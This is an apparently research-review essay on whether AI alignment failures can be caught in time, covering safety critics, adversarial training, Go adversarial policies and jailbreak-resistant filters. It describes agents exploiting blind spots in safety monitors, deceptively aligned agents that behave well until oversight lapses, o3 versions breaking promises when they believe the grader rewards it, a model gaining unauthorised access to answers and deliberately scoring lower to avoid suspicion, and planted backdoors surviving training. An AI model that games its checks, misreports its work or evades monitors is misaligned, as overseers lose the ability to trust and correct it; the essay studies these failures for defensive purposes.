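Leike himself thinks researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because they can understand what models produce. If models become so capable that people can't follow their actions, improving them would feel like raising a score on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust. Much of his hope rests on building an AI that is as good as humans at alignment research and more trustworthy, then letting it solve the harder problem. Anthropic made little progress in 2025 on supervising difficult tasks without clear right answers, although he thinks researchers can make enough of the work measurable. A reader replied that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, whereas many copies of one model may all make the same mistake.

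Evan Hubinger of Anthropic thinks most current models are pretty well aligned. But in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, from November 2025, he argues that researchers have met only the easy versions of the hard problems. The misaligned models they have found mostly revealed their misalignment, for example by stating bad intentions in their written reasoning. He worries most about long-term reinforcement learning on tasks such as running a company, because such training rewards gathering resources and influence. He thought developers had done too little of it to learn its effects. He wants to study the problem in model organisms, AI systems that researchers deliberately make misaligned in a way they know how to detect.

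Hubinger also thinks a misaligned model could do lasting damage without being able to take over. Companies will probably use it to help design its successor, and it could sabotage the safety research so that the successor shares its aims. A more capable model could then act on them. Gradual progress might not protect people from this, because every release could look like a small improvement on the last.

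Other assessments from 2026 fall between these views. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that models become more aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough to match the rising stakes. *How hard a problem is alignment?* judges alignment to be harder than developing the steam engine but probably easier than the Apollo programme, and guesses that researchers have done 10–20% of the work.

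### How much has to carry over

Optimists reply that the strength of the one-attempt argument depends on how much of what developers learn from survivable failures also applies to the fatal one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI development takes ten steps and that existing safety methods have a 5% chance of failing at each step. If nobody notices any of these failures, the chance of getting through all ten steps is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If developers catch and fix nine in ten, it is about 95%. If they do so for the first five steps but catch none in the last five, because the systems have become too complicated to check, it is about 75%.

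Small steps therefore help only while developers can still see what goes wrong. Pessimists sometimes compare AI alignment to relying on Newton's theory, which made excellent predictions for centuries but would badly misdirect a probe travelling near the speed of light. The only early warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight drift in Mercury's orbit. Engineers who increased a probe's speed gradually would have seen the errors grow. AI developers might not get such a warning, because a system's opportunities can change abruptly even when its abilities do not. The decisive advantage Carlsmith describes is one such change.

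### What would count against it

Garriga-Alonso has named developments that would count against his view. Aligning each new model might stop getting easier, even in cases people can still check. Values might drift further from the original with each generation, or capabilities might start to advance in much larger jumps. Researchers disagree about how to measure these jumps. Hubinger says progress is smooth but exponential, so the gap between successive models keeps growing. One critic replied that ratings based on benchmark scores have risen at a roughly constant rate, while the length of the tasks AI can complete has grown exponentially.

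A lack of visible failures is harder to interpret. Alfour expects that a dangerous system won't misbehave in the real world until it thinks it has enough power to succeed, so good behaviour before then fits both sides' predictions. Christiano described a laboratory result that would be more informative. In it, an AI tries to cheat, its overseer corrects it, and it behaves well until it is capable enough to disable the overseer, which it does without any failed attempts in between. This would show that steadily improving behaviour can precede a sudden betrayal, but also that researchers can discover such a betrayal in the laboratory.

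Christiano expected a demonstration like that to persuade the leading companies to slow down, and thought concern about AI might delay development by one or two years in a typical bad case. He also described ways the warning could fail. Companies might understand the danger, find no good remedy and continue after a short delay. Deceptive alignment might arise without first appearing in a similar laboratory test. Or developers might use human overseers to train the behaviour away, but it could return in systems that humans could not stop.

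## The disagreement over whether the danger lies in the environment or in the agent's choices

Optimists expect developers to learn from survivable failures how to prevent fatal ones. Robotics researchers have worked on a similar problem for about a decade, because a robot that breaks itself while learning may not be able to try again. Their main tool is the safety critic, which blocks actions that it predicts will lead to an accident. Safety critics have greatly reduced accident rates in simulation and sometimes on real robots, so it matters whether they would also restrain an AI system capable of catastrophe.

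Someone who thinks AI risk comes mainly from environmental hazards, like the stairwell, will expect better hazard detection to help a lot. Yudkowsky, Cohen and others who worry about takeover think the main danger is a failure the agent chooses, perhaps at a moment when nobody can stop it. If they are right, experience with falling robots may be a poor guide to that danger.

### How a safety critic works

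Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, give a typical design. Somebody labels each state 1 if it is unsafe, for example because the robot has fallen, and 0 otherwise. The critic then estimates the chance that taking action a in state s will lead to failure:

Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) × γ × E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here I(s) is the label, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy takes there, and E is the average over what might happen next. The number γ, slightly below 1, makes failures further in the future count for less. Training adjusts the network until the two sides of the equation match on the recorded experience.

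The formula lets the critic learn from one accident about the steps that led up to it. Suppose γ is 0.8 and the household robot drives straight into the stairwell. The move that takes it over the edge scores 0.8, the move before that 0.64, and the tenth-last move about 0.11. If the designer sets the threshold at 0.3, the critic blocks the last five moves, and the robot has to choose something else. If every action it considers scores above the threshold, it takes the one with the lowest score.

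Srinivasan and colleagues trained in two phases. A simulated robot first practised where failures did no harm, favouring actions that scored just under the threshold because these show most clearly where the boundary lies. It then learned a harder task with the critic switched on. A four-legged robot that had practised at 0.3 metres per second learned to walk at 0.4, falling around 5% of the time. Without a critic, the same algorithm fell about three times as often. In a game with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the agent fell 1% of the time. When a robotic hand learned to turn a cube, the critic reduced drops but made the robot worse at the task.

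These are good results for a robot that can get up again, but the failure rate must be far lower when a failure would be catastrophic. The method's safety proof doesn't close this gap, because it assumes that any action that can lead directly to an unsafe state does so with at least some minimum probability. The proof doesn't cover an action with a one-in-a-million chance of doing so unless designers set the minimum that low, and then the critic has to estimate such small probabilities accurately.

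### Learning from accidents that never happened

*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) still lists the scarcity of unsafe examples as an obstacle for critics. Researchers have found several ways to learn more from a small number of accidents.

One approach is to have a person block each catastrophic action and record the attempt. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested this in three Atari games. It classed certain events as catastrophic, such as moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong or losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. For about four and a half hours, a person watched a new agent play in slow motion and replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one. The researchers then trained a second network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and it screened every action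 from then on.

Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the human and then the Blocker in place, agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths fell from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000. Agents that were penalized heavily for catastrophes but not blocked never stopped causing them. In Pong, the researchers traced this to the forgetting effect. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 30%, so the blocking had to be permanent.

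The Pong Blocker learned from about 120 attempted catastrophes, none of which happened. A person took 0.8 seconds to judge each observation, and one observation in 166 was a catastrophic attempt, so collecting the examples took 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about four and a half hours. An agent that had already learned to avoid the danger would make roughly one attempt per 100,000 observations, so collecting 120 examples from it would take about 110 days of human attention, even though the hazard is easy to describe.

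In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) deliberately collected unsafe examples. In navigation tasks, they placed the robot in various spots and steered it into the nearest obstacle. Before the real task began, a critic that scores danger and a separate recovery policy that only tries to reduce it both learned from these crashes. During the task, the ordinary policy proposes each action, and the recovery policy takes over if the critic's score is too high. The method's ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method's in six simulated tasks, and 3 times higher on a physical robot arm that had to avoid obstacles. In one task, it still performed well when the researchers cut the crash data from 20,000 recorded steps to 1,000. When violations occurred, the recovery policy was usually already in control, so the critic had detected the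 danger but the robot couldn't escape it. The researchers suggest that such a system could call a human at that point.

A designer can also make the critic pessimistic. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) added a term to training that raises the estimated danger of actions the current policy favours and lowers it for actions already in the data. The critic then rates untried actions as riskier than the data alone would justify. In simulated walking, driving and block-pushing tasks, this cut failure rates by up to half compared with earlier methods. But they note that an agent that learns only from its own experience must fail a few times to learn what failure is. Failures persisted even when they set the permitted rate to zero, because the critic was inaccurate early in training.

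Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, used the failures of weak agents to find those of a strong one. After 300,000 episodes of training to stay standing, their simulated humanoid still fell about once in 110,000. Earlier versions fell far more often, so the researchers trained a predictor on the starting positions from which those versions fell, then tested the finished agent from the positions the predictor rated most dangerous. They typically found a fall within 33 episodes, about 3,100 times faster than random testing. In a driving simulator, the search was 198 times faster. With the predictor, estimating the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three took 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000.

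The method works because the predictor only has to rank situations. If a crouched start is ten times as dangerous as an upright one for weak and strong agents alike, the weak agents' falls reveal which start is more dangerous for the strong agent, even though they greatly overstate its risk. Uesato and colleagues state that this requires weaker agents to fail in related ways. Replaying situations that caused falls in training was less reliable. For one humanoid it found no failures, although the agent could still fall from other positions.

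### Where the training data run out

The proof by Srinivasan and colleagues also assumes that the practice data cover every state and action the robot will meet later. More recent experiments have tested critics, and the safety filters built on them, where this isn't true. (A filter corrects a dangerous action instead of only rejecting it.)

*CrossSafe* (2026) trained one filter on four kinds of robot at a time and tested it on a fifth. The robots' ordinary planner had collisions in 64.1% of attempts. The filter cut this to 39.8% on the robots it had trained on and to 49.8% on the unfamiliar one, so more than half of the reduction carried over. On the Franka Panda arm, collisions fell only from 66.0% to 60.4% when the filter had never trained on it.

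In *CrossSafe* the researchers changed the robot, but an agent can also reach unfamiliar states through its own choices. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) describes a cart that balances a pole while moving to a target. One policy pursues the target, and a safety policy takes over if the risk gets too high. In one failure, the safety policy took over before any mistake had happened, but the cart still failed. The target-seeking policy had a different objective, so it headed for states that the safety policy had rarely visited in training.

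The usual remedy is to treat unfamiliar situations as dangerous. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a filter that blocks an action if its estimated safety is low or the system is too uncertain about what would happen next. Ju and colleagues trained several critics and combined their estimates pessimistically. With this method, simulated four-legged robots had fewer severe failures when the experimenters added noise, pushed them or changed the terrain.

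Training the policy together with its filter also helps. Cinun (2026), in *SAFTER*, built a filter that checks whether the robot could still get back to safety after an action. In a very unfamiliar environment, the robot succeeded 61.4% of the time when training accurately accounted for how the filter altered the policy's actions, and 6.2% of the time when training used a crude approximation. *FAITH* (2026) also trains the policy through its filter, and proves a result for a perfect filter. However, it states that the learned filter only approximates a perfect one, so the proof guarantees nothing about the robot in use.

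These filters clearly help in unfamiliar conditions, though less than in familiar ones. For environmental hazards, the remaining problem looks like one of ordinary engineering. More varied practice, better detection of unfamiliar states and more cautious thresholds should all reduce it.

### What falling robots take for granted

Stairwells stay in the same place and look much alike, so a critic can generalise from a handful of accidents. The theorems about learning from a mentor need a similar assumption.

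Falls are also easy to label. Saunders and colleagues deliberately chose catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment. They contrast these with losing a point in Pong, where a mistake may make the loss unavoidable hundreds of frames before it happens. A harmful plan by the maintenance agent on the power network might be more like the lost point, because each command could look routine until the protective relays were off.

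The critic's formula also assumes a particular policy. Because a′ is that policy's choice, Q(s, a) is the chance of failure if the policy acts from then on. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore compute it for a policy that the critic is already screening. If they used the reckless early behaviour instead, careful actions near the stairs would look deadly only because reckless ones used to follow them.

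The dependence of safety on the policy is a technical nuisance for stairs, but it may be the main issue for an agent with administrator access to a power network. The access is safe if the policy carries out maintenance and unsafe if it would disable the relays to serve its own ends. A critic trained on data from the maintenance policy will correctly score the access as safe. If further training changes the policy's aims, the score will stay the same until somebody collects new data.

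A defender of critics can reply that a critic could also take into account the agent's aims and whether anyone is watching. This is right in principle, and it shows that the line between environment and agent is partly a matter of how we classify facts. But the critic would then need examples of agents with harmful aims in situations where nobody could stop them, and nobody can safely collect those from the real world. Simulations and deliberately misaligned models can provide substitutes, and the dispute is then about how realistic they are.

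### An optimiser and ten missed states

Numbers help show the difference between an agent that stumbles into danger and one that is drawn to it. Suppose an environment has 10,000 states, 1,000 of them unsafe, and the critic recognises 990 of the unsafe states (99%) with no false alarms. An agent that moves at random but is kept out of those 990 states would be in an unsafe state about 0.1% of the time, compared with 10% without the critic.

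Now suppose the agent earns reward. Safe states give at most 1 point, but one of the missed states gives 3, perhaps because skipping a safety check saves time. Training pushes the policy towards the permitted state with the highest reward, so once the policy has found that missed state, it goes there every time. The failure rate rises from 0.1% to 100%, even though the critic is as accurate as before.

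| How the agent reaches a missed state | Failure rate with 10 missed states | Failure rate after repairing 9 of them | What testers see |
|---|---|---|---|
| By accident, moving at random | About 0.1% | About 0.01% | The true rate, if they run enough trials |
| By optimisation, because a missed state pays best | 100% once training finds it | Still 100% if the best-paying one remains | Frequent failures |
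| By design, entering only when nobody can correct it | 0% until an opportunity arises | Unchanged if a usable state remains | No failures |

Saunders and colleagues found that optimisation can lead an agent to a gap in its oversight. Agents that play Road Runner often learn to die at a precise moment on the first level, because this lets them replay part of it and collect more points than they could on the harder second level. An early Blocker prevented this at first, but after 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. The agent had learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. That position looks different from the rest of the game, so the Blocker presumably failed to detect the danger. The agent was not aware of the Blocker. It found the gap through random exploration, and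 the reward reinforced the behaviour.

The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames, and the retrained version cut the average death rate by a factor of 20. This is encouraging, since an exploit that happens constantly is easy to notice and repair. But an agent had already found a different exploit against an even earlier Blocker, and the final version still failed to prevent some deaths.

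In Pong, by contrast, the Blocker stopped every attempt by an agent that the researchers had trained to seek out the forbidden part of the screen. This is the best evidence for treating danger as part of the environment, because it shows that what an agent is trained to seek matters only where the critic is wrong. But the forbidden zone in Pong is a single strip, which 120 examples can cover. Road Runner has many more ways to die, and catastrophes can presumably happen in even more ways in the real world.

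Critics also consistently underestimate danger when the policy is trained to pick actions with low estimated danger, as Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) found in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*. Suppose every available action has a true 10% chance of causing an accident, and the critic's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The estimates are correct on average, but the lowest of ten averages about 5.4%, the lowest of a hundred about 2.5%, and the lowest of a thousand about 0.3%. The policy picks the action with the lowest estimate, which is the one whose danger the critic underestimates most. A more capable agent with more options will find larger underestimates, unless the critic improves to match.

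Gao and colleagues checked this by comparing two standard methods' estimates with the true accident costs, averaged over 1,000 episodes, and found underestimates in all the environments they show. Their remedy stores previously visited unsafe states and raises the estimated danger of similar states. It greatly reduced violations, but like other remedies of this kind, it can only store states where something has already gone wrong.

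*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, calls models that help train or check another system "helpers", and separates the main system's ability to exploit a helper from its incentive to do so. FAR.AI subjectively rates the risk as highest when the helper's score is the training reward, and lower when developers use the helper only to audit a finished system. Some incentive remains even then, because developers who discard training runs that fail the audit are selecting for runs that pass it. A critic that only blocks actions is an intermediate case. It contributes nothing to the reward, but an agent can still get more reward by getting past it.

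Better helpers do not necessarily close the gaps. FAR.AI's researchers trained an opponent that beat a superhuman version of KataGo, a Go program, 97% of the time. Training the opponent took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. KataGo is not a safety critic, but the result shows that a system can be excellent on average and still have weaknesses that an optimiser using much less computation can find.

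Using several critics helps only if they make different mistakes. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if their failures always coincide. In the example above, three critics that independently miss 1% of the unsafe states would probably have no missed state in common. If all three learned from the same accidents and miss the same ten states, an optimiser gets past three critics as easily as one.

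### An agent that waits

Exploits that raise the reward show up quickly, but an agent that waited for a situation in which nobody could correct it would leave no such trace. Suppose one of the ten missed states is a moment when the maintenance agent has access to the relays and the monitoring system is down. A deceptively aligned agent has reason to avoid the other nine, even if they offer high reward, because entering them would lead to retraining. Testers would then see a perfect record, and fixing the critic's errors in those nine states would improve its statistics without making the agent safer.

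Whether training produces agents like this is an empirical question, and researchers have started to measure one part of it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, asked whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to pursue the approval of its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. This is hard to tell from behaviour, because a model that pursues the grader's approval and one that pursues what its developers intend will act identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

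The researchers separated the two by changing what the models believed. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents, such as memos and news articles, describing a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and a company leadership that insists on honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences swapped. Both copies then took the same test, in which the model must promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, but can complete its coding task only by breaking that promise.

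The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded task completion, and 24% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the effect of the belief grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A test that tempts the model to falsify regulatory reports gave a similar pattern. Across 14 coding tests, the grader's influence on harmless matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks, also grew over the training run, while the models' preferences between users, company leadership and EU law changed much less.

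The late version was therefore honest largely when it thought honesty would score well. Højmark and colleagues argue that this kind of motivation fails exactly where oversight is missing or flawed, because the approval the model was tracking is gone. They also explain why the standard remedy may not work. Developers can fix a robot's trouble with stairs by training it on stairs, but a model that correctly predicts what the grader wants will score well in every new training situation, so training has nothing to correct.

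This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can change what a model responds to, but weaker evidence about agents that wait for oversight to lapse. The study's measure does not distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim. Only the second has a clear reason to behave well until oversight lapses. The first might become unpredictable without a grader, which could be dangerous, but its failures would probably appear earlier and be less competent. The tests also covered a narrow range of tasks, and a broken promise about an editing tool is far less serious than a catastrophe. OpenAI's released models also go through safety training, which these versions did not.

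Højmark and colleagues also collected cases of models that adjust their behaviour to a checker. In one, from Anthropic's documentation of its Claude Mythos model, a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score would have looked suspicious. That model was trying to control what its overseers would notice, which none of the robots or game-playing agents did. But it was still pursuing a good result on its task, so this was an exploit with some concealment, and developers did discover it.

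### Which lessons carry over

Changing the environment protects against all three kinds of failure. A gate across the stairwell works whether the robot slips, takes a profitable shortcut or has planned for weeks to go down the stairs. The equivalent for the power network is a relay that no software command can disable. This partly supports the view that danger lies in the environment, since even an agent with terrible aims needs an opportunity to act on them. But the protection lasts only until the agent finds another route, and a more capable agent will know of more routes.

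Two lessons from safety critics seem likely to hold for language-model agents. Saunders and colleagues found that screening must be permanent and separate from the policy, because the policy's own caution comes and goes with further training, and nothing about that finding is specific to Pong. They also showed that blocked attempts can replace real catastrophes as training examples. A company does much the same when it stops its agents' most alarming commands and has people review them, although an agent that waits before trying anything harmful would produce no alarming commands to review.

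A critic that catches 99% of hazards in ordinary operation may catch none of the ones an optimiser chooses, and developers can't tell from its error rate on random states whether this will happen. Blocking unfamiliar actions is a more useful defence, since it would have stopped the Road Runner agent if the system had classified the corner of the screen as unfamiliar. But an optimiser can also find states where all the critics are confident and wrong.

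Learning from weaker agents is the hardest lesson to judge. It worked well for the humanoid because the early and late versions had the same weaknesses to different degrees. It should also work for an exploit if earlier versions have already found similar loopholes, but it could mislead for an agent that waits. The early version of o3 was much less sensitive to its grader than the late one, so a predictor trained only on the early version might well have underestimated how conditional the late version's honesty would be.

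### How to settle the open cases

Developers could test a critic by freezing it, rewarding an agent in simulation for getting past it, and publishing the failure rate alongside the usual one for ordinary behaviour. They could then repair the critic and repeat the test. If the failure rate under attack fell towards zero on complex tasks, as it did in Pong, agents that optimise against the critic would be a manageable problem. If every repair led to a new trick, as in the first rounds of Road Runner, critics would be useful mainly against accidents. This process is close to adversarial training, whose record with language models is disputed.

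Uesato and colleagues' method would also be worth repeating on language models. Researchers could train a failure predictor on early versions from a long reinforcement learning run and check how many of the final version's failures it finds. The o3 versions would be a demanding test because what they responded to changed during training.

For agents that wait, the most promising approach may be to extend the experiment by Højmark and colleagues, who already count a monitor in deployment as a kind of grader. Researchers could lead one copy of a model to believe that a monitor screens its actions and another copy to believe that the monitor has stopped working, then give both a chance to cause serious harm in a simulation. A large difference in behaviour would show that the model's restraint depends on being watched, and researchers could find this without switching off a real monitor. Finding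 no difference would be less informative, because the implanted beliefs did not always influence the models in the original study, and a model waiting for a real opportunity might want better evidence than a few thousand documents before it acted.

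## The disagreement over whether adversarial training removes rare failures

Adversarial training fixes failures that somebody has found. Its value in preventing catastrophes depends on whether it also fixes failures nobody has found, and researchers disagree about how well it does so. Since 2022 they have tested it on a story generator, chatbots, Go programs and the filters that protect commercial AI models.

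### The injury filter

At Christiano's suggestion, Redwood Research tried adversarial training on an invented catastrophe. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, a language model received three sentences of fan fiction and had to add a fourth in which no character was injured. The rule was arbitrary, but violations, like real catastrophes, were too fuzzy for a program to check, so people had to judge each case. The system generated sentences until a smaller network, the classifier, accepted one.

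The researchers set the threshold so strictly that the classifier rejected about a third of the proposals, which barely affected the quality of the stories. Even before any adversarial training, the filter reduced the share of continuations that introduced an injury from about 2.4% to 0.003%. Finding one failure by random sampling would have required labeling about 30,000 continuations, at a cost of around $10,000. Contractors trying to fool the classifier needed only 20 minutes per failure, or 13 minutes with an editing tool that Redwood had built.

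The researchers then retrained the classifier on 1,492 examples that contractors wrote to fool it, about 12,500 automatic paraphrases of those, and about 4,900 examples that contractors made with the tool.

| Measurement | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on ordinary stories | 0.003% | 0.002% |
| Contractors' time to find a failure, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
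| Contractors' time to find a failure, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Adversarial training doubled the effort needed to find a failure but did not measurably change the ordinary failure rate. Of the 100,033 test examples, 2,447 contained injuries, and every version of the classifier missed two or three of those. By a rough calculation, reliably detecting even a halving of the rate would take about 1.5 million labelled examples, which would cost $500,000 at the same price per example.

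Better attacks also cancelled much of the gain. Contractors with the tool broke the final classifier in 26 minutes, not much longer than contractors without the tool had taken to break the original. Examples that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on earlier versions, so most of its remaining weaknesses had been there from the start.

Redwood's team later said that its first announcement had been too positive and that it regretted giving a misleading impression. The team had hoped to build a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury. Ziegler told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing". After the paper came out, one researcher used the tool to write a story with a sudden, graphic death in about 40 minutes, and the classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10%.

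Another check showed that the classifier had learned little from the attacks. With a cut-off of 50% instead of the strict threshold, it classified more than 99% of the held-out examples made with the tool as harmless, although labellers had marked most examples of this kind as injurious. The team suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to flag telltale signs in the contractors' examples.

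The team did not conclude that adversarial training fails. The classifier was small, and the researchers updated it only once while contractors were using the tool. The contractors' instructions also encouraged borderline cases over blatant ones. The task itself may have been misleading, because a classifier can let an injury through by misunderstanding a sentence, whereas an AI takeover requires competence, and a highly capable system should find it easy to refrain from one. That is a fair reason to expect better results elsewhere, but only if the system is trying to refrain, which the injury filter could not test.

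### Removed, moved or concealed

Adversarial training can remove a failure, so that no input produces it. It can also fix only the inputs people tried, while similar ones still trigger the failure. Or it can hide the failure, if the system learns to recognise when people are searching for failures and behaves well only then. Retesting the old inputs can't show which of these has happened, because the system would pass in all three cases.

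Ziegler linked his team's two measurements to two strategies a deceptively aligned system might use. It might wait for a clear sign that it has left training, and adversaries try to imitate such signs. If it cannot tell training from deployment, it might instead misbehave at random, rarely enough to escape testing but often enough to succeed eventually in use. The failure rate on ordinary inputs is meant to capture this random misbehaviour. Filan suggested that a system might also steer events towards a situation unlike any it has met before and fail there. Ziegler replied that the steering would already be unacceptable behaviour, which overseers should detect and stop.

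### Attacks on the model's internal state

*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) used Redwood's injury data, among other tasks, to test latent adversarial training, which alters a network's activations instead of its inputs. The paper scored each method on how well it combined ordinary accuracy with resistance to unfamiliar attacks. On images, latent training improved this score by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. On the injury data, its advantage was about 1%.

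They also reported cases in which adversarial training made matters worse. An image classifier trained against one family of attacks usually became more vulnerable to others. They also planted hidden responses to particular keywords in a language model, then trained it further on examples without those keywords. Under some settings, both ordinary and latent adversarial training entrenched the planted behaviour.

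Hubinger and others reported earlier in 2024 that adversarial training can leave an implanted hidden behaviour in place and make it harder to notice. Results from Casper and colleagues partly confirm this, but a later experiment found that it does not always hold. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) directed the internal attack at a specific kind of misbehaviour instead of at errors in general. They worked on five models in which other researchers had planted a trigger phrase that made the model give harmful answers. Standard training without the trigger helped little, and in one model it strengthened the behaviour. Adding the internal attack largely removed the behaviour from all five, with little loss of general ability.

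This is good evidence that developers can sometimes remove a hidden failure without knowing what sets it off. Doing so required a rough idea of the harmful response, though, and every model tested had fewer than 10 billion parameters. A behaviour tied to a planted phrase may also be easier to remove than one a model acquires on its own.

The same method made models more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it cut the success rates of six kinds of attack from between 9% and 49% to between 0% and 7%, and the model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. On an older Llama model, it did about as well as or better than a strong earlier defence on nearly every measure, using less than a seven-hundredth of the computation. The researchers could still find jailbreaks by hand.

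Their clearest evidence that training can hide an ability came from unlearning, training a model to lose particular knowledge, in this case about dangerous biology and hacking. They retrained the models up to 20 times on the same two examples of the forbidden material. Models that had unlearned by standard methods regained 75% of the lost performance on average, compared with 60% for those that had also gone through latent training. Two examples contain far too little information to teach a subject, so much of the knowledge must have remained in the network, even after latent training.

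More recent work focuses on the drawbacks of adversarial training. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) reports that latent adversarial training needs more than 150,000 examples and can severely reduce a model's usefulness. The paper reports comparable resistance to attack from training models on abstract traits instead, with no mention of harmful requests and a thousandth of the examples. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) uses the same idea, with an internal attack that pushes the model to agree with undesirable statements about its character. If training on character traits also protects against jailbreaks, it must change more than the model's response to particular attacks. This is encouraging for the view that failures can be removed, although developers would still need to test the method against attackers who adapt to the new model.

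*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) offers another way to reduce the computation required, a lightweight alternative to updating all of a model's parameters. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) examines what latent adversarial training changes inside a model. Such work could help establish whether training has removed a failure or only made it harder to trigger.

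### Go programs that keep losing

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent that beat KataGo even though amateurs could beat that opponent. One of the researchers learned to use its strategy by hand and won convincingly against several superhuman programs. These losses happened in a game that should be one of the easiest places to make a system robust, since the best programs are far stronger than any human, an opponent can make only legal moves, and nobody disputes who won.

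Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had already begun, added positions based on the attack to the program's training games. The defended program never lost to the original opponent. But after further training, which took only 8% as much computation as the defence, that opponent won 92% of games with a slight variation on its old strategy. Another opponent found an unrelated weakness and won 91% of its games.

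For the second defence, the researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. By the end, KataGo beat all the earlier attackers in the series, usually losing only a few percent of games. They then trained a new attacker, using less than 5% of the computation spent on the defended program, and it won 81% of games. Nearly all the successful attacks were versions of one basic strategy, which people can easily learn to defend against, but KataGo had learned to counter only the versions it trained against.

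The third defence replaced KataGo's neural network with a vision transformer, a different type of network, trained from scratch. An adapted attacker beat this program 78% of the time.

The nine rounds of adversarial training did make KataGo somewhat more robust. The new attacker's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when KataGo could examine eight times as many possible moves before each turn. But the last attacker in the series, trained with 26% as much computation as KataGo, still won 42% of games when KataGo searched much further. KataGo still failed, though in different situations, and attacks had become harder in some conditions but remained feasible.

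Tseng and colleagues still think a robust Go program may be possible, because defending against any fixed attack took far less computation than finding it. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defences. If researchers could generate varied attacks with less computation, perhaps by latent or relaxed adversarial training, a program could train on many more of them.

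### Filters that held up better

Anthropic has had more encouraging results. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters trained to screen what users send to a model and what it writes back. A language model generated most of the training examples from written rules about permitted and forbidden content, and the researchers added automatically generated attacks. The filters were meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that extract detailed answers to most questions in a dangerous field, in this case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

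Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to find one. None of their 113 reports contained a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten test questions in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. The best participant got fully detailed answers to six.

That prototype was unusable because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A later version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and increased compute by 23.7%. It blocked more than 95% of automated attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone. The researchers also found that larger classifiers and more training data, with more varied examples, generally improved performance. This is the most direct support for the view that robustness grows with effort, although they tested automated attacks, not people who could adapt.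 Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that a bug bounty found one universal jailbreak.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) then tested the older design harder in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Paid attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. Four of these were universal jailbreaks, which took an average of 27 hours to find. Against a redesigned filter that judged each answer together with the question, attackers found two weaknesses in 226,000 attempts, and the only universal jailbreak took 100 hours to find. The rate of discovery halved, but this comparison rests on only two weaknesses in the new filter. If both filters were equally weak and the attempts independent, a difference at least this favourable to the new design would occur by chance about one time in four.

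The next version needed much less compute to run, and the finished system refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, paid attackers found no jailbreak that got answers to all eight test questions in nearly as much detail as an unprotected model would give. Experts working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

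These filters have held up far better than Redwood's classifier or KataGo, and several differences may explain why. They had much more training data than the injury classifier, and in most tests they faced people instead of an automated opponent that could play without limit. An attacker also had to succeed on most of a list of questions, whereas one success is enough for a catastrophe. Anthropic's standard suits the risk of amateurs seeking step-by-step help with weapons, but a safeguard can meet it and still let through single failures. The model behind the filter also wasn't trying to get past it.

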